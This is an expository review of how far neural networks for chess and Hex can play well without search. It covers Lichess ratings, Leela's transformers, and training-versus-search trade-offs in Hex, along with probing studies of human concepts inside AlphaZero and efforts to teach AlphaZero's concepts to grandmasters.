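The claim of grandmaster strength rests on a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895, which the largest network earned in 174 games against people. Blitz games last only a few minutes. Players earn the grandmaster title in slow over-the-board games, where they can spend many minutes on a move, and the required rating of 2,500 is on a different scale. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that no one has tested any of these networks in slow games. They call the networks master-level and say that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence.

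Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points:

- People resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes escape.
- People and programs on Lichess rarely play one another, so their ratings may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than people do.

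Strong players who reviewed the games found evidence for the last explanation. They described the network's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices, and said that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one win against a person, the network gave up a piece to expose the opponent's king. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the opponent could not find the precise moves that led to an advantage and blundered six moves later. A person with an hour left might have found them, so this style probably scores better in blitz than it would in slow chess.

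The network also receives only the current position, without the earlier moves, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had the program check each candidate move for a third repetition and score it as 50% if it found one. This prevents the program from accidentally allowing a draw with its next move, but it still can't detect when an opponent is steering towards a repetition.

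The other weakness appears in won games. The training labels give every forced mate a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or thirty. When several moves all look certain to win, the labels give the program no basis for choosing the fastest, so it may switch between plans, and it sometimes failed to win such games. To fix this, the researchers used Stockfish. If the network scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. The player rated 2,895 therefore did use search at times, but only to finish games it was already winning overwhelmingly.

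### Leela's networks and the results since 2024

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero responded to DeepMind's paper within weeks. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested their networks on 1,000 hard Lichess puzzles rated 2,200 to 2,800. When choosing moves by value, their latest networks solved clearly more puzzles than DeepMind's transformer. Their newest network, BT4, did so even when choosing by policy alone, with one evaluation per move. However, the volunteers took DeepMind's results from a chart in its paper and did not run both networks on the same puzzles.

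Puzzle results can also mislead about playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of Leela's network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points. Most positions in a game have no forced win, and a network trained only to find one plays them worse. The tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran is better evidence for the Leela team's claim. Leela's older T82 network finished 119 Elo points above DeepMind's transformer when both chose moves by value. Ruoss and colleagues accept that Leela's networks are stronger than theirs when neither uses search, and say that they were not trying to build the strongest engine.

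Monroe and Chalmers, two contributors to Leela, described its newer design in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). They trained a network of 243 million parameters on 500 million games that Leela had played against itself, searching about 600 positions per move. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, theirs learned to imitate the search.

Much of the improvement came from how the network relates squares to one another. Many transformers give less weight to distant parts of their input, which suits text. But in chess, a bishop can attack a square at the far end of a diagonal and not the square directly in front of it. Monroe and Chalmers let the network learn a separate relationship for each pair of squares. Their policy network was slightly stronger than DeepMind's transformer and used about a thirtieth of the computation.

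Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, refined the design so that these relationships adapt to the position on the board. Both papers set DeepMind's transformer at 2,299, which puts the results on roughly the same scale:

| Network, playing without search | Elo rating | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer, by value | 2,299 | 427 |
| Monroe and Chalmers (2024), policy | 2,347 ± 10 | 12.8 |
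| Monroe and Chalmers (2024), by value | 2,385 ± 10 | 256 |
| Chessformer (2026), policy | 2,374 ± 37 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer (2026), by value | 2,466 ± 36 | 152 |

When it chooses moves by value, the 2026 network is rated 2,466, about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations a move in DeepMind's tournament (2,470). The comparison is approximate because the two ratings come from different groups of opponents. If it holds, better training and a better design have replaced a small search by an older network. But 400 simulations is very few for AlphaZero, which examined millions of positions per move in its 2017 match against Stockfish.

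*Chessformer* and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of BT4, also call searchless transformers grandmaster-level. The second paper reports that BT4's policy won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. A player who wins 55% of such games would win five in a row about one time in twenty, so the result is weak evidence of how far above 2,100 the network plays.

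Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Leela's network by changing what it learns from. A network that imitates search learns from positions that a searching program reaches, but it reaches different positions when it plays alone. A search also spreads its visits over several moves, some of which make sense only if more calculation follows. They therefore let the network play itself without search and trained it on the results, while penalising it for dropping moves that the original network rated highly.

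The best version gained 17 Elo points, with a margin of about 8 either way, and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues warn that this was the best of many versions they tried, so the true gain is probably smaller. In the puzzles that the retrained networks newly solved, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. The retrained networks learned none of the solutions that the original had given less than about a 5% chance.

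### What the networks still miss

Forced mates show the limits of a single evaluation. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original network's policy on thousands of Lichess puzzles for each length of mate, requiring it to choose a mating move at every turn.

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network fails mostly on the early moves, when the mate is still far away. The number of moves in longer puzzles explains very little of the decline. If the network found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would solve 99.7% of the mates in five. Finding the first move of a mate in five leaves a mate in four, so the last two figures suggest that the network finds that first move about three-quarters of the time. A search that reaches the mate can prove that the move works.

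Search still adds a great deal of strength to a chess network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured the gain for a small engine on its own rating scale. The network's policy alone was rated 1,658, and with 100,000 searches per move the engine reached 3,251. That averages about 320 points for each tenfold increase in search, but the last tenfold increase added only 137.

A network that plays better alone can also improve the full engine. Monroe and colleagues found that Leela gained more than 100 Elo points at all three time limits they tried when their transformer replaced an older convolutional network of about the same size. Versions of Leela with the new network also won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish, which Leela beat in the final of one knockout cup. By contrast, the larger AlphaGo network of 2016 played better alone but was too slow to help the search.

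### An exchange rate from Hex

Chess networks differ in design, training data and size, so their ratings can't show how much search a given amount of training replaces. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this directly in Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two opposite sides wins. The rules are simple, and enlarging the board makes the game harder.

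Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had snapshots play each other 1,024 times per pairing. Because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, Jones could set perfect play at 0 Elo, a natural zero that chess and Go lack. His best networks, playing with search, matched MoHex.

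Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, which might mean that a network had discovered a key idea, but he found only smooth improvement. However, a rating averages over many kinds of position, so a network could suddenly learn one idea without its rating visibly jumping.

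All the networks used a search of 64 positions per move during training. Jones then varied the search during play on the 9×9 board, from 1 position to 512, and looked for combinations of training and search that gave the same strength. With ten times as much training computation, a network needed only about a fifteenth of the search computation to play equally well, down to a search of a single position, where the network plays alone.

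To cut the search by a factor of s at this rate, training has to grow by a factor of

10^(log s / log 15) ≈ s^0.85

Suppose we want a network to play as well when searching one position per move as it now does when searching 64. Then s is 64, and the network needs about 34 times as much training.

Whether this saves computation overall depends on how often the program plays. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), one of Jones's networks needed about 4.12 million operations for each position in its search. A search of 64 positions therefore costs about 264 million operations per move, and playing from one position saves about 260 million of them. If the original training took 10^15 operations, training 34 times as long adds about 3.3 × 10^16. The extra training pays for itself after

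3.3 × 10^16 / 2.6 × 10^8 ≈ 130 million moves

A player makes at most 41 moves in a game on a 9×9 board, so this is at least three million games. The example assumes the network stays the same size, but Jones's exchange rate compares networks of different sizes, and a larger network would need more computation per position.

The rate at which training compute could replace search compute surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to improve one move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. However, training is done once, while search has to be repeated for every move.

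The rate may not apply to larger games. At that rate, replacing a 1,600-visit search in Go would take about 530 times as much training, but this extrapolates far beyond what Jones measured. A 9×9 Hex board is small enough for his networks to reach perfect play, so their strength has a limit that no one has reached in chess or full-size Go. Jones says that the smooth pattern could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

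### Where search helps most

The AlphaZero method uses search to produce the training targets, to choose moves in the training games, and to choose moves when the finished program plays. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examined these uses separately in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero learns a model of what each move leads to and searches within that model, so it can also play video games without being given their rules.

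The researchers used eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale where 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full MuZero, and reported the median across tasks. None of the versions below used search after training.

| Use of search during training | Median score |
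|---|---|
| One step ahead, to produce targets | 46.7% |
| Full search to produce targets | 68.5% |
| Full search to choose moves, one step ahead for targets | 66.7% |

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search helps most during learning, when it produces better targets and leads the program into more useful situations. Using full search for either of these jobs brought the finished network, playing without search, to about two-thirds of full performance.

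This is compatible with the AlphaGo Zero result, in which the raw network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than the complete program, because the two scales measure different things. A network can achieve most of the improvement from random play to full performance and still lose almost every game against the same network with search. Most of the eight tasks also had no opponent to exploit a mistake. The only full board game among them was Go on a small board, played against Pachi at a strong amateur level.

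Hamrick and colleagues found that searching only two steps ahead during training worked surprisingly well, even in Go. This is probably because the network's value estimates already draw on earlier searches, so each round of training can carry back information from a little further ahead.

### In what form does the network hold it?

These experiments show that training can compress part of a search into a network, but not whether that part takes the form of general concepts, local patterns or a calculation the network carries out itself.

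Ruoss and colleagues looked for signs of calculation by varying the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. A network with more layers can carry out more steps in sequence. The 2-layer network solved 55% of the puzzles and the 4-layer network 41%, while the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 80%, 81% and 80%. The large gain from 4 layers to 8 fits the idea that the network needs several steps. But the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, so some of the differences may come from how well each network happened to train. Even if the network does need several steps, that wouldn't show that the steps correspond to moves.

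Another test by Ruoss and colleagues suggests that some of the skill depends on familiar patterns. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order but move as usual. Against programs on Lichess, the smallest network's rating fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in Chess960. General ideas about king safety or trapped pieces should still apply from a shuffled start, so the network was relying partly on arrangements that ordinary openings produce. The group did not report the same test for its largest network, whose rating might have fallen less.

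Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. Monroe and Chalmers's network assigned a 93% probability to the only drawing move and a 76% probability to a draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the position as a seven-pawn advantage for itself. A search has trouble with a fortress because nothing decisive happens within the moves it can examine, while a network can learn that positions of this kind end in draws.

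In another game, Leela advanced a pawn to trap an enemy rook, a move the network gave a probability of 37%. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn that the trap depended on, the probability fell to 5%, although losing a pawn left White worse off in material. The probability therefore depended on whether the trap worked, or on something that usually accompanies a working trap. Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions because they were striking, and they changed only the board, not the network. A network that had learned this particular arrangement of rook and pawns from its 500 million training games could have produced the same results.

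## Human concepts found inside AlphaZero

Researchers have also looked for general concepts directly in the internal activity of AlphaZero's chess network. Earlier studies had found human concepts inside image classifiers and language models, but those networks learned from data that people produced, while AlphaZero learned only from its own games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for more than 200 human chess concepts. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind or Google, and one was Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps, adjusting the network's weights on a batch of 4,096 positions at each step. They saved a copy of the network every thousand steps and examined these copies without search. A longer 2021 version of the paper, with the same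 title, lists every concept and describes the method in more detail.

### Where the labels came from

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their labels from the scoring formulas in Stockfish 8. These cover 13 basic concepts, including material, mobility, threats and king safety, each scored separately for each side and phase of the game. King safety, for example, depends on how many and which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, and how well pawns shelter it.

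The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Most are narrower, such as whether a side has both its bishops, whether it has a pawn pinned to its king, or whether the opponent could checkmate in one move if it were their turn.

Each label reflects only one version of the concept. Another engine or a grandmaster would score king safety differently, so a probe might fail even if AlphaZero represents king safety, because its version differs from the one in the labels.

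The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it.

### How the probes worked

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights w and a constant b that minimise

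average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|w| + |b|)

Here z is the block's output for a position and c is the label. The first term measures the probe's error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the network's activity. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns its weighted sum into a probability.

For concepts with a numerical score, the researchers measured success by

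r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that has learned nothing scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing also scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

The researchers ran the same probes on three controls: the raw input, the network with its random starting weights, and a set of random labels. The probes always scored zero on the random labels. For many of the real concepts, they also scored low on the raw input and in the untrained network, so the higher scores in the trained network must come from what it learned.

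For each concept, McGrath and colleagues then plotted the score in every block at every stage of training, in what they call a what–when–where plot. In many of these plots, the score stays low until about 32,000 training steps and then climbs quickly. Within the trained network, the score rises through the early blocks and levels off by about the tenth. Stockfish's total evaluation, which combines all its other scores, reached an r² above 0.75 in the tenth block after 64,000 steps. The plots from a second training run matched those from the first.

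### Material and king safety

AlphaZero's input shows where every piece stands, so a probe can predict each side's total material from any block, even in an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes could predict the difference between the two totals only after the network was trained, and better in later blocks. In principle, a probe could calculate the difference by adding up the pieces, but the sparsity penalty stops it from using enough of the input to do so. The trained network must therefore represent the difference in a small number of activations.

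A linear probe can read Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of pieces to the position, from the early blocks of a well-trained network but less well from the later ones. This drop appears after about 100,000 training steps. The later blocks may discard the information after using it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Game Changer*, a 2019 book on AlphaZero's chess, had already argued from the games that AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish.

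To find out how concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement, the researchers tried to predict its value estimate from the concepts alone:

predicted value = tanh(w·c + b)

In this formula, c is a list of concept scores, and tanh keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The weights indicate how strongly each concept is associated with a high estimate. When c held only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled close to the pieces' textbook values by about 128,000 steps.

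The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. In the average of three training runs, material and space were the first to have a measurable weight, at 2,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats had none until after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially only from 32,000. Probes for these concepts began to succeed at about the same time. The 2021 version of the paper gave a somewhat different order, with material first used at 16,000 steps and space appearing late, but material still came before king safety.

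These weights describe AlphaZero's estimate but don't show how the network computes it. If positions with an unsafe king usually have some other feature that lowers the estimate, king safety will get a weight even if the network doesn't use it.

### What the probes read poorly

Some concepts scored low everywhere, and a few stayed near zero. Many of these involved pawns. One was the number of a side's pawns on the same colour squares as its only bishop, which matters to human players because such pawns block the bishop. The probes also did fairly badly on Stockfish's score for threats, though they did well on specific threats, such as whether a side can capture the enemy queen.

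McGrath and colleagues think their method may partly explain some low scores. Suppose the network uses activity at a queen's square to mark that the queen can be captured. To read this reliably, the probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares, but the penalty on its weights may leave only those for the squares where queens most often get captured. The probe would then miss some of the information the network has. Pawns are more numerous than other pieces, so the penalty may affect pawn concepts more. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

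In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was most wrong, it rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did. White could capture the black queen in all 12. Stockfish evaluates such positions as they stand because its search will play out the exchange of queens. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to take the coming capture into account.

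Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one, and did so more accurately in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead.

### AlphaZero's openings and human history

The researchers also compared how AlphaZero's choice of first move changed during training with how human choices have changed since the fifteenth century. They measured variety by entropy, which is highest when all moves are equally likely. White has 20 possible first moves, so the maximum is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

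| Player | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy, over a million training steps | 4.32 bits | 2.86 bits |
| Human games, from 1400–1800 to the late twentieth century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits |

AlphaZero began training by choosing among all 20 possible first moves and narrowed to the equivalent of an even choice among about seven. Early human players almost always moved the king's pawn two squares, and later players spread their choices over the equivalent of about four moves. McGrath and colleagues say the reason for this difference is unclear. Their human sample has only 135 games from before 1800, and surviving records mostly show relatively expert play, while AlphaZero's record starts with random moves. AlphaZero's training games also include deliberate randomness, which keeps some probability on weak first moves.

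AlphaZero learned the standard openings quickly. After 25,000 training steps, its policy was still spread roughly evenly over Black's 20 replies to the king's pawn. By 60,000 steps, it gave four standard replies 80% of the probability, up from 20% at the start. It had developed the concept of material slightly earlier, which suggests that the network had to learn roughly what pieces are worth before it could tell good openings from bad.

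Different training runs led to different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main third moves that experts now consider about equally good. Two training runs gave the Berlin defence, which Kramnik made popular, probabilities of 93% and 89%. Two others gave 89% and 86% to the older alternative, a pawn move. But the concept plots were similar in the two runs that the researchers compared. The concepts a network learns seem to depend on the game itself, and its choice between equally good moves on chance.

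### Kramnik's assessment

Kramnik reviewed games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, 100 for each pairing. He gave his opinions before he saw the probe results.

| Versions, by training steps | Results of the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions |
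| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version understands king safety better, especially when the sides have unequal material |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version is better at telling which attacks will succeed |

(The figures printed for the last pairing add up to only 80 games.)

His order, material first and then king safety, agrees with the one from the value estimate. This is useful support because his judgment doesn't depend on Stockfish's definitions. However, AlphaZero normally searches when it plays, so he was presumably judging the network and its search together.

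Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactical skill (winning material by force) before positional skill (slowly improving its position). To test this, McGrath and colleagues had each pair of versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences are small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence. The tactical gain was larger in both periods, though one might expect the positional gain to be larger in the second if positional skill came later. Quiet openings also lead to more draws, which compresses rating differences.

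### Looking for features without labels

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the network's activity into recurring patterns. It approximates the 256 numbers at each square as a sum of 36 non-negative patterns. A researcher then looks at where each pattern appears on the board and tries to work out its meaning.

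Some patterns in the early blocks had a clear meaning. One marked the squares that pieces could reach along diagonals. It covered moves of up to three squares in the first block and longer moves in later blocks, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. A pattern in the third block counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out an exchange.

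Most of the patterns in later blocks remain unexplained. The scores for human concepts also stop rising about halfway through the network, so the second half must be doing something that the list of concepts doesn't cover. It may be choosing between moves or computing properties that human players have no name for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* examines the second possibility.

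### Testing use as well as presence in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues combined probes with tests of play to study a Hex network at 21 stages of its training on a 9×9 board. The network was the strongest of those Jones had trained for his work on training and search.

Hex players learn to recognise patterns of cells that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell would join them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. The researchers tested nine concepts:

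- the bridge and three larger patterns that connect pieces in the middle of the board
- patterns that guarantee a connection to an edge
- two kinds of ladder, a run of forced moves along an edge, one that the defender can stop and one that the attacker wins
- dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them
- captured cells, which effectively belong to one player already

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with the same pieces scattered. They also made a control version of every board by moving the contents of each cell to another cell, always by the same rule. The shuffled boards hold the same information but have no meaning in Hex. A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well on both versions, because a consistent shuffle only renames the cells. If a probe on the network's activity does better for real boards than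 for shuffled ones, the difference must come from the network's processing. The researchers call this difference selectivity.

The probes succeeded on most of the concepts that help a player connect but did less well on dead and captured cells. Selectivity was also low for the ladders, because they occur in few arrangements along the edges and a probe could easily recognise them even on shuffled boards.

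Which layers represented a concept best depended on how soon it mattered. The final layers best represented a pattern that was already joined to both edges, so that using it would win at once, but the middle layers best represented the same pattern when it was unconnected in the middle of the board. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a pattern joined to the edges takes more layers to recognise, or that the final layers represent whatever bears directly on the next move. They did not test either explanation.

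To test whether the network used each concept in play, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which it would lose unless it did. In the test for the bridge, for example, the opponent takes one of the two cells, and the network loses unless it takes the other. By the end of training, the network could use all the connecting patterns to win. For dead and captured cells, the researchers had the network play out games and checked whether it ever wasted a move by filling such a cell. It did in 25% of the tests.

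A wasted move doesn't always show a gap in what the network has learned, because its training, like that of DeepMind's chess transformer, doesn't favour the quicker of two certain wins. The researchers therefore built the other tests so that any wrong move would lose.

### Does search find a concept first?

The Hex program with search began to pass the tests of play about halfway through training. The policy network alone began to pass them later, and the probes' scores improved after play had started to improve. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers a concept and the network then learns it by imitating the search, which is what the AlphaZero training loop should produce.

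But a program can pass these tests by searching, without having learned the concept. In every test position the opponent was one move from winning, so a search that looked two moves ahead could find that every reply but the correct one lost. The researchers acknowledge that a program could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by interrupting an opponent who is about to win. The order in which test results and probe accuracy improved is also uncertain, because a 5% improvement in one may not be as easy to detect as a 5% improvement in the other. The experiment does establish that search was choosing the right moves in these positions before the policy network could do so alone.

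The same network also had to learn the layout of the board, because its input is a plain list of cells that does not show which ones are adjacent. The researchers compared the weights that the network's first layer attached to each cell. Neighbouring cells came to have similar weights only after play had begun to improve, so the network did not learn the geometry first and the concepts afterwards.

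### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, therefore describes probing as correlational. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) relies mainly on interventions for evidence that a network uses such information.

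Controls address a different concern, that the probe computes the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network. An untrained AlphaZero network receives the same board as a trained one, so a probe that computed king safety by itself should succeed on both. The shuffled boards in Hex serve the same purpose.

Research on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of Othello moves, illustrates how difficult it can be to choose a good control. In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to one's own colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Li and colleagues tried to read the colour of each square from the model's activity. Linear probes made many errors, but more powerful probes had an error rate of 1.7%. The powerful probes failed on a randomly initialised network, so they were not working out the board by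 themselves. Later researchers found that linear probes also succeed if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) then tested how accurately the board could be reconstructed using only where players had placed discs, ignoring all the flips. This method got 76% of squares right with black and white labels, and 80% with "mine" and "theirs". It accounted for what a linear probe could read with black and white labels, but with "mine" and "theirs" the probe recovered the real board, including the flips. A high score may therefore reflect a simple shortcut, and a probe can miss a representation because of the labels chosen.

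McGrath and colleagues avoided the labelling problem because AlphaZero's input and their concepts both describe the board from the perspective of the player to move. Their test on the raw input also guards against shortcuts, but only those a sparse linear probe can find. They did not compare each concept with a simple substitute, so a probe for king safety, for example, might be measuring how many attacking pieces are left on the board.

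These controls also can't show that the network uses a concept. The tests of play in Hex come closer, because they show that the network both represents the bridge and can play it correctly. But the link between the representation and the play is still only a correlation, because the researchers never checked whether the network fails to play a bridge on the boards where the probe fails to find one, and they didn't alter the representation to see whether play changed.

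McGrath and colleagues explain why intervening is hard. If an enemy rook attacks a queen that stands directly in front of its own king, moving the queen away to prevent its capture would leave the king in check. Changing one concept on the board also changes others. A researcher can change the network's activity instead, but this may produce a combination that never occurs in real positions, and the output may then mean little.

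*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* raises the further doubt that a probe might read a concept from a network's activity even if the network doesn't represent that concept explicitly. The paper compares the network to a climate model, where one can find a jet stream in the output even if no single part of the model stands for it.

### Sparse features in newer chess networks

Recent work tries to find the network's own features first and name them afterwards. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of the one under study from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. As *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) sets out, it minimises

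‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x is the original activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version and h is the list of feature strengths. A related tool, the transcoder, uses such features to imitate what a layer computes.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies transcoders, and a similar method for attention layers, to Leela's BT4 network. Lin, Jin and colleagues guessed each feature's meaning from the squares where it was most active. They then wrote a rule for that meaning and tested it on other positions, measuring precision (how often the rule holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule holds).

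| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible check by an enemy rook or queen on a half-open file | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A threat of mate in one by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A position that the network rates above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

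The low recall for some features may mean that the network splits one human concept into several narrower ones. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistent each feature's meaning was, giving the transcoder features an average of 4.15 and the network's individual neurons 2.05.

Lin and colleagues also removed features from the network's activity and measured how much the probability of a move changed. In one position, White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but BT4 gave the mating move only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They found that information about a bishop supporting the queen contributed to the mating move, and traced the move's low probability to features that gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role. This is direct evidence that the features affect the choice of move, although it comes from a few positions examined in detail.

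Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on MAIA-3, a chess network from a series built to predict human moves. To avoid picking only the clearest of its 8,192 features, they annotated the first 20 in each layer and judged them highly interpretable. But human concepts are less surprising in a network that imitates people than in AlphaZero.

Simple linear probes are still useful for detecting a known property. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse features did not consistently beat them at this. Sparse features are useful mainly for finding properties that nobody has labelled, and for testing what those properties do.

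The three main studies differ in which objections they can answer:

| Study | Controls on the reading | Tests of play | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | raw input, random network, random labels | Kramnik's review of games | none |
| Lovering and colleagues | shuffled boards, raw input | forced positions for each concept | none |
| *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* | written rules, ratings by players | individual positions | removal of features |

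The newer work supports the finding that chess networks contain concepts people recognise, and adds evidence that some of them influence the network's moves. But that evidence covers only narrow features, such as which squares a bishop controls or which piece a rook defends. None of the features that Lin and colleagues list represents king safety or mobility as a whole. BT4 might combine many narrow features into a judgement of king safety, or it might respond to each threat separately without forming one, and a probe for king safety could succeed in either case.

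## New concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Probes for human concepts would miss these. The researchers then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

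"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and represents it as a direction in the network's internal activity. The activity in one layer is a list of numbers, z. A direction is a list of weights of the same length, v, and the weighted sum v·z scores how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe uses the same calculation, but it learns its weights from labelled positions. Here the positions have no labels, so the weights must be found another way.

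### Contrasting a good line with worse ones

They come from search. Starting from one position, Monte Carlo tree search finds the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, along with lines that it visited less or valued less. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity t moves into an inferior one. The researchers look for the weights that

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

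where T is the length of the lines. The inequality requires the score to be at least as high in the preferred line as in the inferior one after every move. As in the probes for human concepts, minimising the weights pushes most of them to zero. (As printed, the inequality also holds when every weight is zero, so the actual calculation must exclude that answer, for example by requiring a minimum gap.)

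Suppose a layer has only three numbers, which are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) after a move of the preferred line and (0.3, 0.6, 0.5) after a move of an inferior one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which satisfy the inequality. The weights (0, −1, 0) also satisfy it, with scores of −0.2 and −0.6. A second inferior line with the numbers (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) at the same point rules out (0, −1, 0), because those weights give it a score of −0.1, which is higher than the preferred line's −0.2. This is why the researchers compare the preferred line with several inferior ones, which branch off at different moves.

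A good plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The concept should then be weaker in the preferred line, so the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts because AlphaZero's preference between them may be arbitrary.

The starting positions come from AlphaZero's own games. Schut and colleagues took two versions of the network 75 Elo points apart and kept positions where their policies disagreed about the best move. The differences between the two versions must have developed late in training, so they are less likely to be basic.

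Finding a direction is weak evidence of a new concept by itself, because with up to 16,384 weights to adjust, some direction will separate almost any preferred line from a few inferior ones. The researchers acknowledge that many of their directions apply to only one position or represent concepts people already know. The evidence for new concepts therefore depends on how they filtered the directions.

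### Can a weaker network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a direction is useful for teaching another network:

1. Find other positions whose preferred and inferior lines satisfy the inequality with the same v. The researchers call these prototypes.
2. Choose a student. This is the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the fully trained network, the teacher, in less than 20% of the prototypes.
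3. Train the student on some of the prototypes, so that its policy comes closer to the teacher's.
4. Count how often student and teacher choose the same move in the remaining prototypes.

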